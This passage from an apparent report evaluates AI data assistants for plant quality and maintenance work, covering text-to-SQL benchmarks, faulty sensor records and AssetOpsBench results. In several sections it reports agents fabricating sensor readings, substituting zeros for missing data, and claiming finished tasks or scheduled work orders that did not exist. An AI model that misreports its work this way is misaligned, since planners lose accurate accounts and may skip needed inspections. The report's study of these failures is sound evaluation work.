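ESQ-Bench doesn't yet show how often silent divergence happens. Mishra and colleagues report rates of 92% to 99% among the queries that passed, but the automatic version of their measure flags nearly any query whose text differs from the reference, even though a correct query can be written in many ways. They applied the full definition to only four questions and found no divergence. Their main example compares the sum of a column with the sum after replacing missing values with zero. SQL skips missing values when it adds, so the two sums differ only if every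 value is missing.

The benchmark has 550 questions about six made-up databases, from a ten-table sales system to a bank with 177 tables. Given descriptions of the tables, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote 489 queries that ran, and 307 of them matched the reference. The other 182, a third of all the questions, ran but returned something else. Among the queries that ran, accuracy fell from 79.8% on the simplest databases to 57.2% on the most complex. Queries were more likely to go wrong when the question required joining more tables.

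Mishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the table descriptions. Only 314 queries ran, of which 239 were right and 75 wrong. The descriptions therefore added 68 correct answers and 107 wrong ones with no error message. Most site owners would accept that trade only if something else caught the wrong answers. These results also make a drop in database errors poor evidence that an assistant is improving.

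Execution accuracy can be too strict as well as too lenient. Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL*, tested four openly available models on a real aviation maintenance database, using questions written by another model. The best, DeepSeek-V3, scored only 24.1% on execution accuracy but 81.5 out of 100 on a softer measure that gives credit for partly matching results. In one case, a model correctly named the repair shop with the most tickets but left out the number of tickets, so its answer failed completely under execution accuracy. The softer measure can be too lenient for a plant, since a list that misses one of ten overdue inspections still scores well.

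Testing on several databases instead of one reduces lucky matches, though not reliably. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had two SQL experts review answers from two SQL-specialised models without knowing how either test had scored them. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that had passed on a whole set of databases. They rejected only about 36% of the answers that had failed, so most of the failures were not clearly wrong. Vague questions and faulty reference queries explain some of these disagreements.

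### Whether stronger models solve it

Better systems make fewer semantic errors, but nearly all the errors that remain are silent. *Reward Blindness* (2026) compares four systems on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases from many fields. With simple prompting, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 59% correctly, and 589 of its 684 wrong queries were semantic errors. The best system used the same model with more elaborate preparation. It answered 68% correctly, and 490 of its 497 wrong queries were semantic errors. The extra preparation cut all other errors from 95 to 7.

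Newer models started from about that point. Chen and colleagues at ByteDance tested GPT-5.5 on 113 questions from a benchmark of large company databases. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on MongoDB, a database with its own query language. The table compares these results with those from the battery plant and ESQ-Bench. The last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Model | Source | Valid queries | Correct | Valid but wrong |
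|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Jeong, wide table | 98% | 38% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Mishra and colleagues | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mishra and colleagues | 87% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *AptMQL-Bench* | 98.5% | 57% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues | 96% | 62% | 34% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, except for the two that Mishra and colleagues tested on the same questions. The stronger of those two made about a third fewer silent errors.

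The models often lack information rather than skill. No model can work out from column names alone whether a plant counts reworked units in its yield. Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 100 questions about a retail database. Given only the table structure, the three answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly, with no significant difference between them. With a short document of definitions, all three reached about 68%. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells software for maintaining such definitions, but they published their data and code.

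Yet the best scores on public benchmarks are now very high. Spider 2.0 is a set of questions about large business databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the best-known version of Spider 2.0 rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% by September 2026. On BIRD, the top entry reached 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for human experts. The Spider 2.0 entries are whole systems built around a model, which explains how they can score so far above GPT-5.5 on its own.

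The 96.7% score is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy a plant can expect. It measures agreement with reference queries that contain many errors. The benchmark databases are also public, and textbooks and tutorials describe many of them. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that these benchmarks largely overlook questions that depend on a company's private knowledge.

Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the analytics vendor TextQL, built a test that avoids some of these problems. They simulated a food delivery company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, so they knew the true answer to every question. The 210 tasks include forecasts and decisions as well as queries, such as which accounts to ban for fraud. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models, solving 34.8% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%.

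Many of the failed attempts used sound methods on the wrong data. One task was to work out whether discounts had paid off, separately for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for seven days, but the contract stays on file for weeks. Twenty-four attempts determined membership from the contract dates, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol also started from the contract dates, but then found 1,057 orders from supposed members who had received no member benefit, and started again from the billing history. Successful attempts typically included this kind of check against a second source. An assistant at a plant could similarly compare the number of units in its yield calculation with the production order. With the careless join, it would have found 115 units against an order for 100.

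Another task was to count the location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app sends one every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only one an hour. In 46 of 47 attempts, the count was wrong for every month. GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted it.

Apart from such gaps, the simulated company's records are tidier than most. Tomitsuka and colleagues left out figures that don't reconcile and old tables that overlap with current ones, so that each question would have one clear answer. The consultants who helped design the database called this its biggest difference from their customers' systems.

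## Sound queries on faulty plant data

Few plants keep records as tidy as that simulated company's. A query can use the right table, station, measure and dates and still return a wrong answer if the records don't match what happened on the shop floor. Comparing it with a reference query would not reveal the error, since the reference query reads the same bad records.

### A frozen vibration sensor

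Suppose a sensor on a pump bearing measures vibration in millimetres per second, and the historian stores one reading a minute. Until noon the readings vary between 1.9 and 2.3. At noon the reading freezes at 2.1. The bearing then begins to fail, and by midnight it is actually vibrating at 5.7 mm/s.

The next morning, a maintenance planner asks what the pump's vibration was yesterday. The assistant averages the right sensor's readings over the right day and reports, "Vibration averaged 2.1 mm/s, unchanged from the day before." The table compares the historian's readings with the bearing's true vibration, which is assumed to rise steadily after noon.

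| Period | Recorded average (range), mm/s | True average (range), mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight to noon | 2.1 (1.9–2.3) | 2.1 (1.9–2.3) |
| Noon to midnight | 2.1 (2.1–2.1) | 3.9 (2.1–5.7) |
| Whole day | 2.1 (1.9–2.3) | 3.0 (1.9–5.7) |

The assistant reported the recorded average accurately. The day's minimum and maximum also look normal, because both come from the morning. Even the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings vary, falls by only about 30% from the day before. The sign of the freeze is 720 identical readings in a row from a machine whose vibration had varied all morning. But the query returned a single number, so no model could have detected the freeze from the result alone.

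Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, tested raw readings and summary statistics at Hitachi and found that LLMs detected and classified equipment faults best from summarised data. This gives designers a reason to send the model statistics instead of raw readings, but the model can then detect only the faults that those statistics show. For example, the longest run of identical readings would expose a frozen sensor, while the average can hide it.

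A reading can freeze because the sensor's electronics lock up, or because the connection fails and the collecting software keeps storing the last value it received. Many data historians store a quality flag with each reading to mark suspect values, but a query that selects only the time and the value leaves out the flag. Checking the flag won't always catch a locked-up sensor either, because the sensor may keep sending readings that the historian flags as good.

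### Other faults and how they read in a summary

Sensor drift is harder to see than a frozen reading because the values still change. If an oven's temperature readings drift up by half a degree a month, the assistant will report that the oven is running hotter, and someone may turn down an oven that was curing parts correctly.

When readings are missing, the software may fill the gap with the last value or draw a straight line across it. Suppose a compressor's power meter goes offline from 10:00 to 12:00 and the compressor trips at 10:30. The filled series shows two hours of normal running, so the summary omits the trip.

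A zero can mean that a machine was off, that the true measurement was zero, or that a program wrote 0 where it had no reading. A compressor that draws 40 kW for eight hours and then shuts down averages 13.3 kW over the day. An assistant that compares this with a day of continuous running may report that power use fell by two thirds. That is true of the energy bill, but it doesn't show whether the compressor became more efficient.

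Mixed units can put a ranking in the wrong order. Suppose most of a plant's vibration sensors report millimetres per second, but one replacement reports inches per second. A query that sorts by the stored number will rank a bearing vibrating at 0.3 in/s (7.6 mm/s) below healthy bearings at 2.1 mm/s.

Mismatched clocks can make an effect appear to come before its cause. In a German plant in winter, the MES might use local time and the alarm log UTC, which is an hour behind. An operator stops a pump at 14:00 and an alarm follows five minutes later, which the log records as 13:05. When the records are combined, the operator appears to have taken 55 minutes to respond to the alarm.

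Late records make the most recent period look better than it was. If laboratory results for the night shift arrive at noon, the assistant will count fewer defects at 08:00 than at 13:00, and it may not mention in the earlier answer that results are outstanding. A daily defect chart would then show a drop for the most recent day every morning.

Work orders depend on what people enter. A technician in a hurry may close a job with the first code on the list. If ten seal leaks carry the code for bearing faults, the assistant will count the codes correctly but name the wrong component. Models can add errors too. Zhou and Patel used an LLM to label old work orders, and an assistant that counts such labels will report any labelling mistakes as maintenance history.

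### Records that go astray between databases

An assistant often reads a copy of the plant's records that has been rearranged for analysis, and copying can introduce errors even when the original records are correct. Chethan found two such errors while building the simulated plants.

One mistake put a station's quality data under another station's name. The program that built the analysis tables applied the match between records and stations in the wrong direction. Nobody could have seen this with data from only one station, but it became obvious once several stations had nonconformance reports.

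None of the safeguards against invented names would catch this. The model chooses S4, a valid station, from the fixed list, and the function adds S4's correct label, "bonding", to rows that belong to a different station. As Chethan argues, the simulator and the assistant can never disagree about which identifiers are valid, because both read them from the same file, but the defect was in the code that used the file. An engineer might still have caught it from the failure codes, since in these plants each code belongs to one station, and bond-line voids make no sense at the riveting station.

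The other defect dropped records at shift changes. For some tables, including those for defects and inspection values, the copying program stores the latest creation time it has read. On its next pass, up to 30 seconds later, it fetches only rows with a later time. At a shift change, several operations can create records at almost the same moment. If the program runs after the database has saved one record but before it saves another with the same creation time, every later pass skips the second record, and no error message appears.

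Chethan fixed this by fetching rows with the same time or a later one and then removing duplicates. This handles ties, but it would still miss a record created at 13:59 that reached the database after the program had copied one from 14:01. That can happen in a real plant when a terminal loses its connection and sends its entries later.

The yield looks too high if the copy lacks failed inspections and too low if it lacks passed ones. Records lost at every shift change could also make quality falsely appear to change with the crew.

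The 72 correct answers in the identifier experiment were based on data from the same simulator. That data had no empty required fields, no broken links between records, and no sensor readings. The answers therefore show how the assistant performs on clean records, but provide no evidence about how it handles frozen sensors or gaps.

### Chiller 9 and the missing forecast

Scenario 507 of *AssetOpsBench*, the suite of industrial maintenance tasks, tests whether an assistant notices a problem that the question doesn't mention. It asks for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9 in the week of 27 April 2020. According to the expected answer, the assistant should find the power sensor and retrieve its history. It should then see that power was 0.0 from 20 to 25 April, conclude that the chiller was not running, and explain that the data are insufficient for a forecast.

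Every technical step can succeed here and still lead to a bad answer. A forecasting program that receives six days of zero readings will probably predict more zeros, and the assistant can then report an expected consumption of 0 kWh. That forecast will be right if the chiller stays off, but the readings don't show whether someone will restart it on Monday, which is what the planner needs to know.

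An analyst would check other signals before deciding what the zeros mean. The benchmark's Chiller 6 has twelve signals, including run status, cooling load, schedule and power. If Chiller 9 had the same set, a run status of "off" and no cooling load would confirm that the chiller was idle. A run status of "on" with a normal cooling load would suggest a dead power meter. The schedule might show when the chiller was due to restart.

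*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which used the benchmark to study defences against malicious instructions hidden in data, reports that scenario 507 is impossible to complete as written because Chiller 9 has no recorded sensor history in the benchmark's environment. After pooling runs from five models, each in three configurations, the researchers found 29 of the 141 tasks impossible to complete as written, 14 of them because of Chiller 9.

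In that environment an assistant finds no readings, so it should report that there are none. If it reported six days at 0.0, it would match the expected answer with invented readings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* discarded some apparent successes because the agent had substituted zeros for missing data or claimed success without support, though it does not say on which tasks. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) also lists fabricated sensor readings among the benchmark's failures. *AssetOpsBench* gives no separate score for scenario 507, so it is unknown how often models pass it.

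### How often models notice bad data

The most direct measurement comes from outside industry. In *RADAR* (2025), Gu, Zhang and colleagues took 53 questions about clean tables from fields such as health, education and business, then planted faults that would make a straightforward calculation wrong. A question might ask for the average taxi fare per mile, with a few impossible fares in the table. The planted faults affected at most 10% of the rows and were of five kinds:

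- empty cells
- placeholders such as -1 or 9999
- implausible extremes, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- mixed formats or units
- contradictions, such as a trip that ends before it starts

The models could write and run Python code, and they also received the whole table as text. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine model configurations.

| Model | Clean | Empty cells | Placeholders | Extremes | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
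|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |

The instructions warned the models about all five kinds of fault, a warning few people on a shop floor would give. On the other hand, an answer counted as correct only if the model repaired the data as the experts had. A model that calculated the naive average and added a clear warning would have failed, although a planner might have found its answer useful.

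Code helped models with calculation more than with judgement. Gu and colleagues found that models often applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with an empty cell, without working out what was wrong with the data. With code, o4-mini answered 68% of questions correctly when the right repair was to delete rows, but only 45% when it had to work out the correct value from other cells.

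These are 2025 models, and newer ones are good at finding planted faults when asked to. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tables of 1,000 rows, some of them from public data on predictive maintenance and energy use in the steel industry. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly overall, with individual scores ranging from 77.6% to 86.8%.

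Many of those questions indicated that something was wrong. For example, one was about which column to use to exclude problematic rows. A planner who asks for average vibration gives no such hint. The gap between the two benchmarks may therefore reflect differences in the questions as much as progress in the models. Neither benchmark tests the newer models on unannounced faults.

Noticing a fault may not be enough either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then secretly altered the tool's output. They scaled each number up or down by a factor of up to two and reversed its sign in half of the problems. On average, the models put the altered number in their final answer in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases on problems they could solve without the tool.

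Rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Some models' written reasoning flagged the number as doubtful and even included the right one, but their answers still gave the user the altered number, usually without a warning. The models were much less likely to accept the same numbers when the user supplied them directly. This matters for plants because historian readings normally reach a model through a tool. Models also can't check a reading the way they can check arithmetic, because they have no independent knowledge of how much a bearing vibrated yesterday.

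Studies of time series that resemble sensor data have mostly measured whether models can handle missing values. *BEDTime* (2025) removed between 5% and 75% of the values from time series and asked models to describe the series. Accuracy held up fairly well with a quarter of the values missing but dropped sharply at half. The study removed values at random, whereas a lost connection at a plant removes a continuous block of readings, which may cover the hours when the machine failed.

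*Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) compared ways of presenting gaps in data to a forecasting model. Filling the gaps with a straight line worked very well, marking them as missing worked somewhat less well, and the paper advises against leaving them out altogether. But it scored only the forecasts. In a plant, filling gaps also means the model can no longer tell the user that, for example, two hours of readings are missing.

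None of these experiments included a frozen sensor or a station's records filed under the wrong name. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026), a preliminary test, provides the nearest evidence. It found that current LLMs catch some faults within a single column but are unreliable when the fault shows only across columns, in the table's structure, or by comparison with outside information. A pump sensor frozen at 2.1 mm/s gives a normal value, so often only the pump's other sensors or a visit to the pump would show that the reading is wrong.

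### Whether repeating bad data is the assistant's error

One view is that the assistant has done its job if it accurately reports what the database contains, and that the instrument team should fix the frozen sensor. An assistant that corrects data on its own initiative may delete genuine readings or fill gaps with invented ones, leaving the user with two sources of error to separate.

But the planner asked about the pump itself, and some benchmarks require more than an accurate report of what the database contains. Scenario 507 requires the assistant to recognise that the chiller was off. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which an assistant had to reconcile heart-rate peaks with location and symptom records. The assistant should have reported that the data failed an integrity check and declined to present any findings as verified, but the models relied too heavily on their tools.

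A wrong answer should count as partly the assistant's error if it could have found the fault in the data with the access it had. It could have counted the identical vibration readings, so the "unchanged" report is partly its error, or that of the engineers if they let it fetch only an average. The missing inspection records never reached its copy of the database, so it could not have known about them unless it could also see the original. If it could see only the copy, the people who run the copying program are at fault, and a stronger model would give the same wrong yield.

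A human analyst in a hurry would also have reported 2.1 mm/s. A careful analyst would have plotted the day's readings, seen the flat line after noon, and compared it with the bearing's temperature or the pump's power. Before reporting a yield, they would check how many records had arrived, when the last one came in, and whether the total matched the production order. If something still looked odd, they would call the operator.

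Software can run most of these checks, but a flat line isn't always a fault. A chiller's setpoint, the temperature staff have set it to maintain, should stay constant until someone changes it. A machine that has been switched off for days should show no vibration. If an assistant warned about every unchanging signal, people would soon ignore its warnings, so someone who knows the plant has to record which signals should change and when.

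## Summaries that claim more than the data show

An AI data assistant can run a correct query on accurate records and still summarize the results wrongly. In an unsupported summary, the figures match the rows, but the text adds a cause, a trend, a degree of certainty or a finished task that the rows do not contain. Checking the query or the sensors won't expose this error.

| The records show | The summary says | Why it doesn't follow |
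|---|---|---|
| More voids at the bonding station on three days when the curing oven ran 2°C cool | "Low curing temperature caused the voids." | Those were also the three coldest days, when the adhesive was thicker |
| Eight NCRs this week and five last week | "Quality at bonding is slipping." | The count may vary this much anyway |
| No leaks in 20 tested pump seals | "The pump seals are in good condition." | Nobody tested the other seals |
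| An error in reply to a request for a work order | "I have scheduled an inspection for Thursday." | The work order does not exist |

The oven example is the easiest to misread because the rows do show low temperatures and voids together. But cold weather could have both cooled the oven and thickened the adhesive. If the thick adhesive caused the voids, a hotter oven may not stop them. To find out which caused the voids, the plant would need data from a warm day with a cool oven, or a deliberate trial.

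The rise from five reports to eight could be chance, because small counts vary a lot relative to their size. If the station averages 6.5 reports a week, the reports arise independently, and the process doesn't change, two consecutive weeks will still differ by three or more reports nearly half the time.

Twenty clean seals are also weaker evidence than they seem. If one seal in ten leaked, a random sample of 20 would still come out clean about 12% of the time. The "BOND-1" report was a more extreme case, because the assistant had not looked at any station's records.

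In the last example, the record contradicts the summary. The work-order software returned an error, but the model wrote as if the request had succeeded. A planner who reads that sentence has no reason to open the job by hand.

### Why a guess reads like a finding

Readers often judge how sure a colleague is by the colleague's wording. An engineer who hasn't looked at the oven log will usually hedge or write less. A model's wording is a poor guide to whether the data support a claim, because the model produces supported and unsupported sentences the same way, by choosing words that are likely to follow the text so far. Quality reports usually name a cause and an action, since people tend to write them after an investigation. A model writing in that style will tend to name a cause whether or not anyone has investigated.

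Grading can make this worse by rewarding guesses. Developers train models on scored answers and compare versions on tests, and many tests give points only for right answers. Suppose a test question asks which of four equally likely causes produced a fault. A guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version would therefore keep the one that guesses.

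A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, a model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Guessing then raises the average score only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if *p* is above 50%, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is above 90%. A missed bearing failure can cost a plant far more than an admission that the data are inconclusive, so the second threshold is closer to what a maintenance planner needs.

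Industrial tests can have the same flaw. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a competition for maintenance agents. On one hidden question, all 35 runs scored zero for completion and zero for hallucination, which the researchers take to mean that the agents declined to act. On another, 86% of the runs contained fabricated or irrelevant material, but completion was also zero, so the completion score alone does not distinguish the two results.

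### How often agents completed maintenance tasks

The competition grew out of *AssetOpsBench*, which IBM researchers and others expanded for the 2026 KDD conference on data mining. *AssetOpsBench* tests the whole process from a question to a written conclusion. Its 141 scenarios cover four chillers and two air handlers, which circulate conditioned air through a building. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how the equipment can fail, and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. Reliability engineers helped write the scenarios over 18 months.

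Four specialist agents share the work. One fetches sensor data, one links faults to sensors, one makes forecasts and looks for anomalies, and one analyses work orders. The researchers tried two ways of coordinating them:

- In the supervised arrangement, a supervising agent calls one specialist, reads the result and then decides what to do next.
- In the plan-first arrangement, a planner writes all the steps in advance and a reviewer checks them. The specialists then carry them out, and a final component combines their results into an answer.

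GPT-4.1 did best of the seven models, completing 65% of the scenarios under a supervisor. It completed 38% when a plan was written first. A likely reason is that the planner sets the steps before any data is retrieved. If the sensor history turns out to be empty, the later steps may still run as if it contained data.

The 2025 version of the paper also scored hallucinations, defined as fabricated or irrelevant information. The same model can hallucinate far more when the program around it changes. Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta, hallucinated in 11% of cases under a supervisor and in 47% under a plan-first arrangement, where some smaller models exceeded 63%.

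Some of the errors came from poor communication between the agents. When the researchers let the specialists ask the supervising agent for clarification, one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. This suggests that requests lost detail on the way to the specialists, as they did in *Chatting with your ERP*. No person answered these questions, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the assistant asked the planner. Giving all the tools to a single agent didn't solve the problem either, as Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% of the scenarios that way.

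### How far to trust the 65%

A run could fail because its summary overclaimed, but also because the agent fetched the wrong data or never answered, so a completion rate of 65% doesn't show how many summaries overclaimed. The score also depends on the grader, Llama 4 Maverick, which compared each run with an expert's description of a good answer. Repeated gradings agreed with each other about 97% of the time, which shows that the grader was consistent but not that it was accurate. In the 2025 version, the same grader agreed with human experts on only 75% of judgements in a sample of 40 tasks.

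The expected answers can also reward the wrong behaviour. In scenario 507, the agent should decline to forecast Chiller 9's energy use. Scenario 511 contains a very similar question about the same chiller, but the expected answer is a finished forecast saved to a file. If the chiller's readings are missing there too, an agent could match that answer only by inventing data or by claiming to have made a forecast when it had not.

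The benchmark stores its records as flat files and documents, as *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* points out. Part of the difficulty is that the agent has to work out for itself how the records relate.

The agents did much better on another 42 scenarios from a live production deployment. They earned near-perfect scores, and a domain expert verified that more than 90% were correct. The researchers have not published these scenarios, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are. Deployed systems often face a narrower range of questions, and their instructions can be closely tailored to those questions. When the researchers removed the worked examples from GPT-4.1's instructions, its completion rate on 65 single-agent tasks fell from 80% to 34%. A plant that gets good answers to the questions its engineers prepared for may therefore get much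 worse answers to other questions.

### Counting the overstated completions

*AssetOpsBench* also has more direct evidence about agents that claim to have finished. The researchers collected 881 runs from the seven models and had GPT-4.1 look for the causes of failure in each. GPT-4.1 could choose from 14 known failure types and add up to two new ones per run. It added one new label to 185 runs and two to another 164, for a total of 513. Software then sorted these into six groups.

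| New failure type | Labels | Share of the 513 labels | Maximum share of the 881 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recovery from an error | 160 | 31.2% | 18.2% |
| Overstated completion | 122 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| Confusing or excessive output | 110 | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| Unhandled tool failure | 53 | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Ignored feedback | 41 | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Invalid action format | 27 | 5.3% | 3.1% |

The last column is calculated as if every label in a group came from a different run. A January 2026 article, also titled *AssetOpsBench* and written by the benchmark's developers, presents the percentages in the third column as the distribution of failures across the 881 runs. Under the heading "Sounds Right, Is Wrong", it reports that agents claimed to have completed tasks in 23.8% of cases. But the six counts add up to 513, not 881, so 23.8% is a share of the new labels. At most 13.8% of the runs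 received the label for overstated completion.

The true rate could still be higher than 13.8%. GPT-4.1 could have filed some false claims of success under one of the 14 known types and missed others entirely. It also graded 105 of its own runs. The count therefore shows that agents overstated their work fairly often, but it isn't reliable enough for a plant to use as a rate in planning.

The same article set 85 points as the threshold for deployment, and no model reached it. GPT-4.1 came closest with 72.4 points for execution, and the article gives the model's main weakness as "hallucinated completion on complex workflows". Missing sensors, conflicting logs and vague descriptions from operators reduced the success rate by 34%. These conditions are common in plants, and a careful summary would claim less when they occur.

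### Guardrails that didn't carry over

The 2025 competition let outside teams try to improve the agents' planning, execution or both. Teams developed their entries on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers tested the best ones on 11 hidden scenarios. Of the 149 teams that registered, 11 received a full ranking. Every entry ran on Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, so the results reflect the design of the surrounding program more than the abilities of current models.

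For execution, public scores did not predict hidden scores. The correlation across 13 entries was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. One entry fell from eight correct scenarios to five, while two others rose from five to seven. With so few entries and scenarios, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. Still, a plant that accepts an assistant after a dozen sample questions knows little about how well it will answer others.

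In each phase, the three questions with the worst results were all about work orders. On each of these six questions, at most 1% of runs completed the task, and between 73% and 90% contained hallucinations. One question required the agent to group three years of corrective work orders for Chiller 9 into bundles. None of the 242 runs succeeded, and 90% contained hallucinations. Patel and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.93 between hallucination and overall quality, but part of that correlation arises because they subtract the hallucination rate when they calculate quality.

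Telling the model not to hallucinate did not reliably help. One planning entry that relied on such instructions and on exact guidance for using the tools scored 71% on the public scenarios but 45% on the hidden ones. Another that relied on varied worked examples fell only from 73% to 64%. Patel and colleagues suggest that the instructions suppressed the errors seen in the public scenarios but left the agent unprepared for others. The two entries differed by only two hidden scenarios, which is a reason to test such instructions on new questions but not proof that they fail.

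The teams' code may be one reason summaries overstate what was completed. Of the 121 execution programs the researchers could examine, 29% caught an error and continued with partial results. The run can still be useful, since the remaining steps may be sound. But unless the program passes the error to the model that writes the summary, the user receives what looks like a complete answer.

The most common failure in the competition was giving no final answer, which accounted for 3,588 of the 36,884 failure labels. This is far less deceptive than a summary that overstates the data, because a planner who gets no answer knows that the question is still open.

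### Whether models know which sensors reveal which faults

To name a cause, a model needs information about what each sensor can reveal. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this with multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of machine, including pumps, compressors and electric motors. The questions come from tables in ISO standards that link each fault to the measurements that can show it. A typical question names a fault and asks which sensor is most relevant, or asks which of several faults a given sensor would not reveal.

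OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did best on the 2,667 questions with a single right answer, at 60.4%. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a sample of 80, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The experts could answer "don't know", and their percentages leave those questions out. A fourth expert, for example, declined 22 of the 40 questions in one quiz and scored 61% on the other 18. The models had to choose from the answers listed, so o1's score includes its guesses.

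The models' knowledge was also fragile. When the researchers reworded the questions and reordered and relabelled the options, o1's score fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. It became more likely to select wrong answers alongside the right one.

With ten options per question, o1 scored 5.74%. Picking one option at random would score about 10%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the result. The instructions didn't say how many answers were correct, and o1 selected 3.7 options on average. Its selections included the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 37% for the same number of random selections. Either the extra options removed nearly all of o1's apparent knowledge, or o1 misinterpreted the format. Either way, its 60.4% score on the original questions is a poor predictor of how well it would pick a suspect from a long list of sensors.

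Looking things up didn't help much either. Of five Llama models that could search Wikipedia and a repository of research papers, only one improved, and only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick's score dropped from 55.8% to 48.4%.

Extra training raises a model's test score without making its knowledge much more robust. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its score rose from 55% to 88%, but fell to between 41% and 43% on altered versions of the same test questions. A search program with no language model scored 73% on the original test by comparing each option with similar training questions. This suggests that the training and test questions closely resemble each other, so the 88% partly measures how well the model remembered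 patterns from its training questions.

### Newer models

Stronger models now beat practitioners at choosing repairs, but their answers still don't always depend on the stated condition. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions generated from 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 kinds of equipment. Each rule links a condition, such as a temperature above 80°F for two hours, to actions that a technician should consider. The best model averaged 73.6%, and the top three were within a point of each other. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a small sample.

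When the researchers then inverted the conditions so that the original action was no longer correct, the best model still chose it 63% of the time. In a plant, for example, a model that has learned to associate a high temperature reading with a blocked valve may recommend checking for a blocked valve even when the reading is low. Its summary can sound expert and quote the right figure even though the conclusion comes from a familiar pattern.

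More than half of the questions concern air handlers, which limits how far this result generalizes. Many questions also come from the same rule, so the researchers estimate that the test is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. The inversion result comes from questions where the model chooses from a list, and a model that writes freely might notice that the reading is low. But rewriting the rules as ordinary prose lowered scores by 4.2 points on average, which suggests that free text does not make the task easier.

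GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, did well at a different maintenance task but still sometimes delivered finished work of little value. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents up to two hours to build a program that predicts wear, faults or remaining life. They tested each program on machines or operating conditions the agent had never seen. They used 24 public datasets on bearings, engines, batteries and other equipment, and compared the results with two simple standard methods. On average, GPT-6 Astra's programs removed 43% of the error those methods made, more than any other agent's.

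All 58 of the stronger model's programs ran, so every task looked complete, but five of them predicted worse than the simple methods. For GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, twelve of 58 did. The agents could not see their scores on the hidden machines, and in all of these cases they could have truthfully reported that the predictor was built and running. A planner would also need to know how the predictor performs on machines left out of its training, and whether anyone has measured that.

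## What a wrong answer does to quality and maintenance decisions

A wrong answer does little harm until someone acts on it, or decides that no action is needed. Quality staff decide whether to ship a lot (a batch of parts made together) and where to look for the cause of a defect. Maintenance staff decide which machines to open and which parts to buy. In any of these decisions, a wrong answer can lead staff to take unnecessary action or skip action that is needed.

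### From the answer to the decision

The worst quality decision is to release a defective lot. An engineer might ask about a lot at 08:00, before the night shift's laboratory results are in. The assistant correctly finds no recorded defects, and the lot ships at 09:00. At noon the failed tests appear in the database, and the plant has to trace the parts and call the customer.

A wrong answer can also make a plant hold a good lot. If the plant holds every lot with a first-pass yield below 85%, the faulty join that turned 90% into 78.3% would stop a lot that had met the limit. Inspectors would recheck good parts while the customer waited.

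A plant can aim a corrective action, a formal effort to remove the cause of a defect, at the wrong station or supplier. If inspectors logged the bonding defects against the testing station, S5, the plant may retrain the testers while S4 keeps producing voids. Buyers may also spend weeks auditing a supplier whose material was fine while bad material keeps arriving from another.

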